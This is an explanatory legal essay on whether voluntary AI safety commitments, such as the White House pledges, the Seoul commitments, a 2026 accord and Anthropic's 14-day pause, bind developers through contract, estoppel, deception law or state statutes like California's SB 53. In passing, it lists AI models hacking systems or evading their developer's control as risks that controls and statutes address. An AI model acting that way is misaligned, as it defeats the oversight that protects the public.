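# When voluntary AI safety commitments that go beyond the law become legally binding

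## Kinds of safety promise and three ways they can bind

A safety commitment is a statement by a developer (a company that trains or releases advanced AI models) that it will do some safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Many of these commitments go further than any law requires. People in the field usually call them voluntary, meaning that the developer chose to make them. Several bodies of ordinary law, most of them much older than AI, can still turn a voluntary promise into a duty that the developer isn't free to abandon.

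Whether these promises bind matters in practice because companies have kept them unevenly. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on eight pledges from 2023, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The scores rest on public disclosures, so a low score can reflect a lack of disclosure as well as a broken promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a finding that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

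### Four audiences

The best-known promises to the public are safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they test their models for severe risks and how they will respond to those risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them within that year. Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary, and developers revise the frameworks over time. The reference list of *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) shows Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at version 3.4, effective in July 2026, and Meta's framework, under a new name, at version 2.1 in October. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its framework must first find out which version applied at the relevant time.

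Companies also make safety promises to governments. The 2023 pledges were made to the White House, as was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An executive order published in the Federal Register in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a narrower voluntary framework with developers. A developer that joins gives the government access to models above a classified threshold of cyber capability for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any authority for compulsory licensing and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. CBS News reported in *White House framework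 for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials finished the framework in August but had not made it public by 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not see what a participating developer had agreed to.

Customers get safety promises in purchase contracts, sales material and answers to the security questionnaires that large buyers send. Unlike most readers of a website, they usually pay for what they get, which will matter to a court.

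The last audience is other companies, such as cloud providers, investors, insurers and rivals in a joint pledge. Auditors are joining this group. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six signatories of the Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledge to hire an auditor is voluntary, but the engagement letter that follows would normally be a contract. The auditor could sue under it over an unpaid bill, but would have much less reason to sue if the developer released a model too soon.

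### An invented example

Suppose the law requires an AI developer only to publish a safety framework and a summary of its tests. These requirements are the developer's legal baseline. The developer goes beyond them by promising to give outside testers 30 days with each model before its release.

The company makes this promise on its website, in a letter to a regulator, and in its contract with a hospital that pays $2 million a year to use its models. Suppose the company then releases a new model before the testers have had their 30 days. The hospital, the regulator and a stranger who read the website are in very different legal positions, even though they all saw much the same words.

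The invented promise resembles the federal scheme of June 2026, but its terms differ. The executive order gives the government up to 30 days of access before a model is released to trusted partners. The invented developer has promised outside testers a minimum period of access before the model's release.

### Three routes to legal force

The most familiar route is contract. Because the 30 days are a term of the hospital's contract, the hospital is the promisee, the party that received the promise, and can sue the developer, the promisor, for breach. Courts usually award money based on the promisee's loss and only sometimes order a party to perform. The hospital can sue without an agency's permission and doesn't have to prove that the developer lied. Patients and members of the public who are not parties to the contract generally cannot enforce the term, unless the hospital and the developer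 meant to give such outsiders that right or the benefit of the term.

A statute can also create a binding duty. A legislature could require 30 days of outside testing, in which case the duty exists whether or not anyone promised anything. Or it could require a developer to publish a framework and then penalise it for departing from what it wrote. This second approach is more relevant to voluntary commitments because it gives legal force to terms the developer chose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) broadly takes this approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) puts the fine at up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and adds that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

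In the European Union's variant, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signing is optional, but the European Commission has indicated that it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

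Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, thinks this movement from promise to statute is normal. His model is aviation, where companies first adopt internal policies, then join wider pledges with governments, then settle on a common practice, which legislators write into law if too few companies follow it or if it proves too weak. This is a plausible account of how safety rules can develop, but it doesn't help someone holding a promise that no legislature has yet written into law. The promise of 30 days in the invented example is in that position, unless the developer has put it in its framework and the law requires the developer to follow the framework.

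A promise can also create liability through its effect on the people who hear it, even without a bargain. This liability takes two forms, one of which is deception. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, published by the law firm Kelley Drye in July 2023, disputed press coverage that stressed how voluntary that year's White House pledges were. The firm argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that break their promises to consumers, and that the states have nearly identical powers. Its best evidence was a series of cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. It conceded that some of the AI pledges left companies leeway by using verbs like "developing" and "prioritizing".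 The FTC does have the power the firm described, but the firm was forecasting when it said the agency would probably use that power on AI pledges.

The other form is promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which a court can enforce a promise without a bargain because someone reasonably relied on it. For example, a small clinic reads the invented developer's website and cancels its own testing of the model as a result. The clinic has no contract term about the 30 days, but it may still have a claim if its reliance was reasonable and a court thinks it unjust to leave the clinic with the loss.

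More than one of these routes can apply to the same conduct. A single early release could breach the developer's hospital contract and also expose it to a deception case over its website. Different people would bring the two claims and seek different remedies.

### Offer, acceptance, consideration and the deed

American contract law grew out of English contract law and still shares most of its vocabulary. The most convenient source for the American definitions is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary that many courts follow although it is not itself law. According to the extracts in the University of Toledo's *Contracts in U.S. Common Law*, parties ordinarily reach agreement through an offer followed by an acceptance, though a court can find an agreement even when it cannot identify either step or the moment the agreement was made.

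An offer is a "manifestation of willingness to enter into a bargain", in the Restatement text that Open Casebook's *Formation* reprints. It must justify the other person in thinking that saying yes will close the deal. The word "manifestation" matters because courts look at what a party showed, not at what it privately meant. *Formation* illustrates this with *Embry v. Hargadine*, a Missouri case of 1907. Embry, who ran the sample department of a dry goods company, told its president that he would quit immediately unless he got a contract for another year. By Embry's account, the president answered "Go ahead, you're all right", and told him to get his men out and not to worry. The company dismissed him about two months later. The trial judge had told the jury that both men must have intended a contract. The appeal court held that this was wrong. If a reasonable man would have taken those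 words as a yes, and Embry did, there was a contract, whatever the president had in mind. A developer that tells a hospital "you'll have your 30 days" is in the president's position, and its private doubts about the testing schedule will not help it.

Acceptance is assent to the offer's terms in a way that the offeror asked for or allowed. It can be a signature, a spoken yes or an act. *Restatement of the Law of Contracts of the American Law Institute* (Williams, 1931), which sets out the first Restatement with notes on Missouri law, covers both promises and acts. If the offeror wants a promise back, there is normally no contract until the other side gives one. If the offeror wants something done, there is none until the other side has at least begun to do it or tendered part of it. Someone who offers a reward for a lost dog, for example, is asking for the dog's return, not for a promise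 to look for it. The hospital accepted by signing. With the website, it is hard to say what a reader would have to do to accept, or whether the developer was asking readers for anything.

Consideration is what each side gives or promises in exchange for the other's promise, and common-law courts normally require it. An English court in 1875 described it as a benefit to one party or some "forbearance, detriment, loss or responsibility" on the part of the other. (Forbearance means not using a legal right, such as a right to sue.) The Restatement instead requires a bargain, in which the promisor seeks the consideration in exchange for the promise and the promisee gives it for that promise. Courts do not ask whether the exchange was fair. In the traditional English example, a peppercorn is enough, even if the promisor has no use for it.

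The hospital meets this requirement easily, because its $2 million a year supports every promise in the contract, including the 30 days, and there is no need to work out what share of the fee paid for testing. The regulator's case is harder because it may have given nothing in return for the letter, and an ordinary reader of the website has almost certainly given nothing.

A promise made after the contract may also be unenforceable. In the English case *Roscorla v Thomas*, a man bought a horse for £30, and the seller promised only afterwards that it was sound. The horse turned out to be vicious, but the buyer could not enforce the promise because he had already committed his £30 to the earlier bargain. The hospital could face the same objection if the invented developer had first mentioned the 30 days in an email a month after the hospital signed.

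Two further limits on consideration are especially relevant to safety promises. An illusory promise, which leaves the promisor free to choose whether to do anything, is generally not consideration. "We will arrange outside testing where we consider it appropriate" comes close to being illusory. Under the pre-existing duty rule, a party also gives no consideration by promising what it already has to do, so it matters that the 30 days exceed what the law requires.

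English law also makes a promise in a deed binding without consideration, so the promisee need not give anything in return. A deed is a document that makes clear on its face that it is a deed. The promisor must sign it with set formalities, usually before a witness, and deliver it. If the invented developer had put its letter to the regulator into a deed under English law, it would not matter what the regulator gave in return. The old American counterpart, a promise under seal, has lost that effect in many states.

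Civil-law countries such as France and Germany generally do not require consideration. Most contracts need only an agreement between parties who intend to be bound, although some one-sided promises need a special form. In Germany, for example, a promise to make a gift normally has to be notarized. A French or German court would therefore spend little time on what the hospital or the regulator gave in return, and more on whether the developer agreed to be bound.

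### The order of questions

Whether the invented developer must keep its 30-day promise depends on several questions. It is best to answer them in order, because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

1. Do the words amount to a promise, or only to a hope, a plan or advertising?
2. Does a statute already require the testing, or require the developer to follow its own framework?
3. If the promise goes beyond the legal baseline, is the extra part enough to count as consideration?
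4. Did the regulator give anything for the promise, and does it have the power to enforce it?
5. What can the hospital claim under its contract, and what can people claim who merely relied on the promise?
6. If nobody has a contract claim, did the website mislead the public in a way that an agency or a court can act on?
7. Has the developer changed or withdrawn the promise since, and was it free to?
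8. What would the developer and the hospital have had to write for the 30 days to hold?

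## Deciding whether the words are a promise

Section 2 of the Restatement defines a promise as a manifestation of intention to act, or not to act, in a specified way. The person who receives it must also be justified in thinking that the promisor has made a commitment. Much writing about safety doesn't meet this definition, including some that companies call "commitments". Lawyers check whether the terms are definite, whether the promisor intended to be legally bound, whether there is a promisee, and whether the promisor has kept an unlimited freedom to withdraw.

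### Definite terms

Under section 33 of the Restatement, terms are certain enough if a court can use them to tell whether a breach has happened and to give a suitable remedy. English judges apply much the same test. In *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), the buyers of a van had agreed to pay the balance "on hire-purchase terms" over two years. The House of Lords held that there was no contract, because hire-purchase deals came in so many forms that nobody could say which one the parties had agreed on.

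The invented developer's 30-day promise does well on this test because a court can count the days and find out when the release happened. The court would still have to decide who counts as an outside tester and how much access they must have, but judges often fill gaps of that size by asking what is customary or reasonable. They can't do the same for "we will test our models responsibly", because they would have nothing to compare the company's conduct with.

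### Intention to be legally bound

English law enforces an agreement only if the parties intended to create legal relations. In business dealings the courts presume that intention, and a party that denies it has a hard case to make. Clear words can rebut the presumption, as they did in *Rose and Frank v Crompton*. In 1913 two English paper firms made a New York company their distributor in the United States. The document included an honour clause, in which the parties declared that they were not making a legal agreement, that the courts of both countries would have no jurisdiction, and that they were pledging their honour instead. When the English firms ended the arrangement early, the House of Lords held that it had never bound them. But the Lords also held that each specific order the New York company had placed and the English firms had accepted was an ordinary contract. A safety pledge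 could likewise have no legal force of its own, while the purchases that customers make under it are binding.

In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining* (1989), the Court of Appeal held that a parent company's statement of its policy was not a promise to keep that policy. A London bank had agreed to lend up to £10 million to a tin-trading subsidiary of the Malaysia Mining Corporation. The parent refused to guarantee the loan and instead gave the bank a comfort letter, in which it stated that its policy was to ensure that the subsidiary could always meet its liabilities to the bank. The tin market collapsed, the subsidiary went into liquidation and the parent declined to pay. The bank won at trial but lost on appeal, where the judges read the sentence as a true statement of the parent's policy at the time. The parent's refusal to guarantee the loan counted against the bank, because both sides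 had known that the letter was a substitute for a guarantee.

This distinction matters for safety frameworks because many of them have "policy" in their titles or describe what the developer does at present. The statement "We test every new model for help with biological weapons" can be true today without committing the developer to test next year's models. A court could more easily treat "We will test every new model" as a promise because it is about future conduct.

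Under section 21 of the American Restatement, a promisor need not intend or appear to intend legal consequences, but showing an intention that the promise should *not* affect legal relations may prevent a contract. An American court would therefore probably reach the same result on the honour clause. The two systems are more likely to differ where the document doesn't say whether it is binding and the setting isn't commercial, because the English presumption of an intention to be bound applies to business bargains. A pledge that companies announce beside a head of government looks more like politics, so an English court might not apply the presumption.

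### A promisee, and limits on withdrawal

The promisee is the person the promisor addresses, even if the two have never met. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a company advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed, and added that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Mrs Carlill used the ball, caught influenza and won the £100. The advertisement was open to everyone, but she had done what it asked, which distinguished her from its other readers. Safety commitments seldom ask their readers to do anything, so it is hard for a reader to distinguish themselves in that way.

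An illusory promise cannot serve as consideration. It also fails as a promise because, according to a comment to section 2 of the Restatement, nobody is justified in expecting performance from someone who has kept the option not to perform. In safety commitments, phrases such as "as appropriate" tend to preserve that option.

A right to leave does not always make a promise illusory. If the invented developer can drop the 30 days only after giving the hospital 60 days' notice, the promise binds it for at least those 60 days. Courts also sometimes enforce a promise that looks empty. In *Wood v Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a contract gave an agent the exclusive right to market a fashion designer's endorsements without stating that he had to do any work. New York's highest court read in a duty to make reasonable efforts, since otherwise the designer would have got nothing from the deal. That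 reasoning applies only where the parties made a deal, and few readers of a public pledge have made one with the developer.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made these commitments in July 2023, eight more did in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight commitments, some much more precise than others.

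| Commitment | Main wording | Could a court identify a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws) | Develop a detailed testing regime, including outside experts, for all major public releases in scope | Partly. It could find out whether outside experts took part, but not how much testing is enough |
| Information sharing | "Work toward" sharing; establish or join a forum | Only for the forum |
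| Security of model weights | Limit access to people whose jobs require it; set up a programme to detect insider threats | Mostly, given internal evidence |
| Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty | Yes |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Develop "robust mechanisms", with no date | Barely |
| Public reporting | Publish a report for every new significant public release in scope | Yes, in clear cases |
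| Research on societal risks | "Commit generally" to empowering safety teams and advancing research | No |
| Society's greatest challenges | "Agree to support" research and education | No |

The reporting commitment is the best drafted of the eight. It lists what a report should include: the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies can withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish, and they can argue about which releases are "significant". But a major release with no report would clearly breach the commitment.

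The commitment on marking content covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system. A company that never develops one therefore doesn't have to mark anything, unless a court reads into the commitment a duty to develop one within a reasonable time.

A scope clause limits every commitment that mentions particular models. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, then represented by GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September text covers models more powerful than the company's own "current most advanced model." "Current" could refer to the day the company signed or the day it releases the new model. On the second reading, a cheap and widely used model slightly weaker than the company's best falls outside these commitments, whatever its risks.

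The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulation of much the same issues takes effect. The word "intend" makes this clause similar to the comfort letter in *Kleinwort Benson*, because it states what the companies had in mind in 2023. Even if a court read the clause as a promise to continue, it would have to decide whose regulations count. California and the European Union have since legislated on some of the same issues, but Congress has passed no general statute on them. It is also unclear whether the commitments end one at a time, as each issue is regulated, or all together. A change of government did not end them. Wang and colleagues point out that the Biden administration's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody undid the commitments.

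The word "voluntary", which the introduction to the text repeats several times, is weak evidence that the companies did not intend to be legally bound. People enter nearly all contracts voluntarily, and the word is much less explicit than an honour clause, which states that the parties do not intend to be bound. The description of the commitments as "designed to advance" a legal and policy regime for generative AI is better evidence, because it suggests that the legal regime did not yet exist. The text also provides no remedy for a breach and identifies nobody to whom the companies owe performance.

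### What the 2025 scores can and cannot prove

When Wang and colleagues checked in 2025 whether companies had kept these commitments, they immediately faced the problem of definiteness, because the text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. They therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment, each taken word for word from the text. They scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, making 480 decisions, based on evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. To find this evidence, they supplemented their own reading with a language-model search tool. Where scorers disagreed, the team developed more specific criteria during scoring.

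The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six best scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst by far on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

That 17% is poor evidence of broken promises because the scores rest on public disclosures. Only the reporting commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and companies have more reason to keep quiet about security than about any other area. Some of the companies largely don't develop their own models, and Wang and colleagues question whether the commitment suits them. Yes-or-no scoring also hides partial compliance, and the scores can't show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing.

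A claimant in a lawsuit could get past some of these limits by demanding internal documents. The missing criteria would be harder to overcome. One indicator, for example, is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. Researchers can choose a working definition of "empowers" and apply it consistently to 16 companies, but a judge who had to invent one would more likely conclude that the company never agreed to anything specific. The study's first recommendation is that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show completion, which is close to what section 33 requires.

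### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On the opening day of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced that Britain and South Korea had "secured commitment" from 16 AI companies. More had joined by February 2025, according to the government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The wording is firmer than in 2023. The companies "undertake" to develop and deploy their most advanced models responsibly, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). English lawyers use "undertake" for binding promises, but the same sentence describes the commitments as voluntary.

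One of the undertakings is quite precise. Each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Anyone could check on the day whether a company had published one. It is harder to judge whether the framework was any good, although the text lists what it should cover.

The most striking clause commits companies not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't apply measures that keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is a promise about future conduct, so it avoids the problem in *Kleinwort Benson*. But the text contains no thresholds. Each company sets its own, with input from governments and others "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk is below them. If a company set its thresholds very high, the clause would hardly restrict what it could develop or deploy.

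The clause isn't wholly illusory. Under the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Publishing a measurable threshold narrows a company's freedom, because the company then has to follow it, revise it openly or break its word. The companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that the companies explain the changes and the reasons in public updates. This duty to give reasons is a real but small restraint. It doesn't stop a company from changing a threshold shortly before a model would breach it. How far a developer may amend its framework in that way is a question about modification.

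The Seoul text also does not clearly identify who receives the promise. The two governments announced that the companies had "agreed", without saying with whom. The possible promisees include both host governments, each company's home government, the other signatories and the public. Home governments come closest to a defined role, because companies are to share with them, or with other trusted actors, details too sensitive to publish. But receiving this information does not by itself make a government the promisee of the whole document.

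### The White House Accord of 2026

The Accord is the shortest of these texts. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 together with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to an ANI news agency report, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), its formal heading was "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It contains four layers of control:

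1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
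4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

A court could tell whether a company has an auditor and a board committee. It would struggle with the content of the audit, because the companies have promised an audit but kept control over what the auditor measures. The longer quotations in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) show that the internal team and the auditor both check whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how the controls are intended to operate. Wheeler (2026) likewise argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the Accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

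Press reports differ on how strong the main verb is. The ANI report describes the document as one that "mandates" the four layers, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that companies "should" establish them. "Should" is advisory. A claimant would rely on the Accord's final passage, which is firmer. In it, the signatories accept that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in laws or regulations, and add that, whether or not the law requires the controls, "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

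The companies in 2023 intended their commitments to lapse once regulation arrived, but the 2026 signatories set no such condition and gave no end date. The 2026 passage also mentions codification, which suggests that the signatories saw legal duties as a possible later step. This is only moderate evidence against a contract, since parties can contract to do something they expect a statute to require one day.

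Trump's description of the Accord as "morally binding" is stronger evidence against a legally binding promise. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared the Accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A remark to reporters isn't an honour clause, because it is not in the document and the companies did not write it. But the US government is the most plausible promisee of the Accord, and its head told the public on the day of signing that the obligation was moral. A government lawyer who later argued that everyone had understood the Accord as a legal contract would have to account for that remark. None of the companies is reported to have contradicted him. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the pact was only "a start".

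In December the companies added dates, which the Accord had lacked. Reuters reported them in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, carried by The Jerusalem Post, after officials met the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By that date the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

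The dates make the Accord more definite. On 1 January, anyone with the facts can tell whether a company has hired an auditor. The board review is weaker, because a company that aimed to hold the meeting and failed has arguably done what it said. The minimum standards have a firm deadline but no fixed content, so a company could meet it with standards that demand very little. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have accepted a timetable, but the pledges remain voluntary and the White House published the dates through one of its accounts on X, so there is no new sign that the companies meant to be legally bound by it.

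### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic made a much more exact promise on its own in November. For the first 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the passage and calls the offer hopelessly inadequate because he thinks developers need to stop, not just slow down slightly. He objects to how little Anthropic promised, but the length of the wait doesn't matter for legal purposes.

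Its terms would easily satisfy section 33 because they contain a number, a starting point and a forbidden use. Some details would still be open to argument. Training has several stages, so somebody has to decide when it ended. Anthropic would presumably also judge whether a model advances the frontier, and some safety research makes models more capable as a side effect. But if Anthropic's staff put a new frontier model to work designing its successor three days after training finished, the company would clearly have broken its commitment.

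The commitment does badly on the other tests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalize them over time. "Unilateral" means that Anthropic acted alone and asked for nothing in return. The essay doesn't invite readers to do anything, so nobody is in Mrs Carlill's position. Anthropic also adopted the wait "as an experiment", without saying how long the experiment will run. A company can normally end its own experiment whenever it likes, which comes close to the unlimited freedom that makes a promise illusory. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like that of employees. They may be able to see whether the company keeps to the 14 days, but seeing a breach would not entitle them to sue.

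### A verdict on each text

The 2023 White House commitments are not a contract, because they have no promisee and show no intent to be legally bound. At least two of them, on public reports and on bounties for finding flaws, are precise enough to serve as contract terms if a company repeated them to a customer in a purchase agreement. Half of the remaining text is too vague for a court to apply.

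The Seoul commitments are closer to a promise, and their word "undertake" would make a stronger test case than anything from 2023, though the case would probably still fail. The companies promised to publish a framework by a set date, and a company that published one in time has kept that promise. The promise to halt depends on thresholds that each company writes, so its force depends on the framework and on any law that requires the company to follow it.

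The Accord is a political commitment. The dates agreed in December will make it easy to embarrass a company that has no auditor in January, but they don't give anyone a contract claim. This conclusion is a little less certain than the one about the 2023 commitments because the government signed the Accord, and a promise made to a named government can raise issues that a press release does not if the government acts on it.

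The 14-day wait is the clearest promise of the four texts, but it is currently the least likely to support a contract claim because no one outside Anthropic is a party to it. The same sentence would probably be legally binding if it appeared in a contract with a cloud provider or an investor, without the words "as an experiment". Any of the four texts could still support a deception claim if it misleads its readers.

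## Checking whether a statute already requires it

A developer's legal baseline depends on when it made the promise, where it does business, and how large the company and its models are. A statute that takes effect later doesn't change the baseline for that promise, although it may independently impose the same duty.

A large developer in California today has roughly the same baseline as the invented developer. SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no minimum period of outside testing. But it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a promise of 30 days of outside testing becomes compulsory if the developer writes it into that framework. Checking the baseline therefore requires reading both the framework and the statute.

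### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained or started training a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

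The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it releases the world's most capable model before then.

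SB 53 still requires smaller frontier developers to publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the state cannot seek a fine under it from a smaller one. The rest of this section assumes that the invented developer is large.

### How a framework becomes binding

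The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. Because of the words "comply with", the developer has a legal duty to follow its own framework. The summary at the head of the bill, written by the legislature's lawyers, leaves those words out, so someone who read only the summary could think the law requires only disclosure.

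The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of third parties to assess risks. SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. It also doesn't clearly require outside testing, since a developer could arguably describe its approach by stating that it uses no outside testers.

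The legislature therefore chose the topics and left most of the content to the developer, which must follow what it publishes. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into accountability that the public can enforce. The state doesn't have to show a promisee, an exchange or an intention to be legally bound, so most of the objections to treating the White House and Seoul commitments as contracts don't apply. The published text still has to be definite enough for a court to tell whether the developer followed it.

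A large developer that includes the Seoul promise to halt, along with its thresholds, in its Californian framework now has a statutory duty to keep that promise. Anthropic's 14-day wait would also become a statutory duty if the company put it in its framework. An essay by the chief executive does not create that duty on its own.

Which document counts as the framework can be disputed. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". If a developer labels one document its legal framework and keeps stricter rules in another, the state may argue that the second document is also part of the framework. The developer would answer that the statute requires "a" framework and that it has published one.

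The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the duty. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. If the invented developer promises testers 30 days to check whether its model helps with biological weapons, that promise clearly fits within a framework. A promise of time to look for errors in medical advice probably doesn't, even if the developer publishes it in the same document, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract to enforce it.

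SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the framework. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This defence does not apply to a failure to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own rules could be liable for breaking them even if the defence protects its claim that it complied.

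### Who can enforce it, and with what evidence

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer skips four promised tests on one model, it may have committed one violation or four. Even $4 million, the maximum for four violations, may be small compared with a large developer's revenue.

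The hospital and the testers can't collect the penalty. SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but it neither grants nor expressly excludes other private claims. A customer might try suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims for restitution or an injunction over unlawful business practices, but only if the practice cost the customer money or property. Plaintiffs often use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful, but it's uncertain whether that would work with SB 53.

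SB 53 also preserves duties and remedies under other laws. If the hospital's contract and the framework both include the same 30-day period, the hospital can sue for breach of contract while the Attorney General seeks a penalty.

Finding out about a breach is harder. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute's text largely supports this objection. SB 53 provides for no audit of whether a developer follows its framework, and it lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

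When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. Outsiders can compare these summaries with the framework and look for gaps. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and the developer may not use a contract to stop them.

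### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of this design. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. It replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with the $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

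Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
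| Duty to follow one's own framework begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
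| New private right to sue over a broken framework | None granted | Expressly none | Expressly none |

The legal baseline depends on the date. In December 2026, only California's duty to follow a framework is in force. A developer that breaks its framework that month can't owe New York a penalty for it, but the same conduct in January 2027 could lead to penalties in both states.

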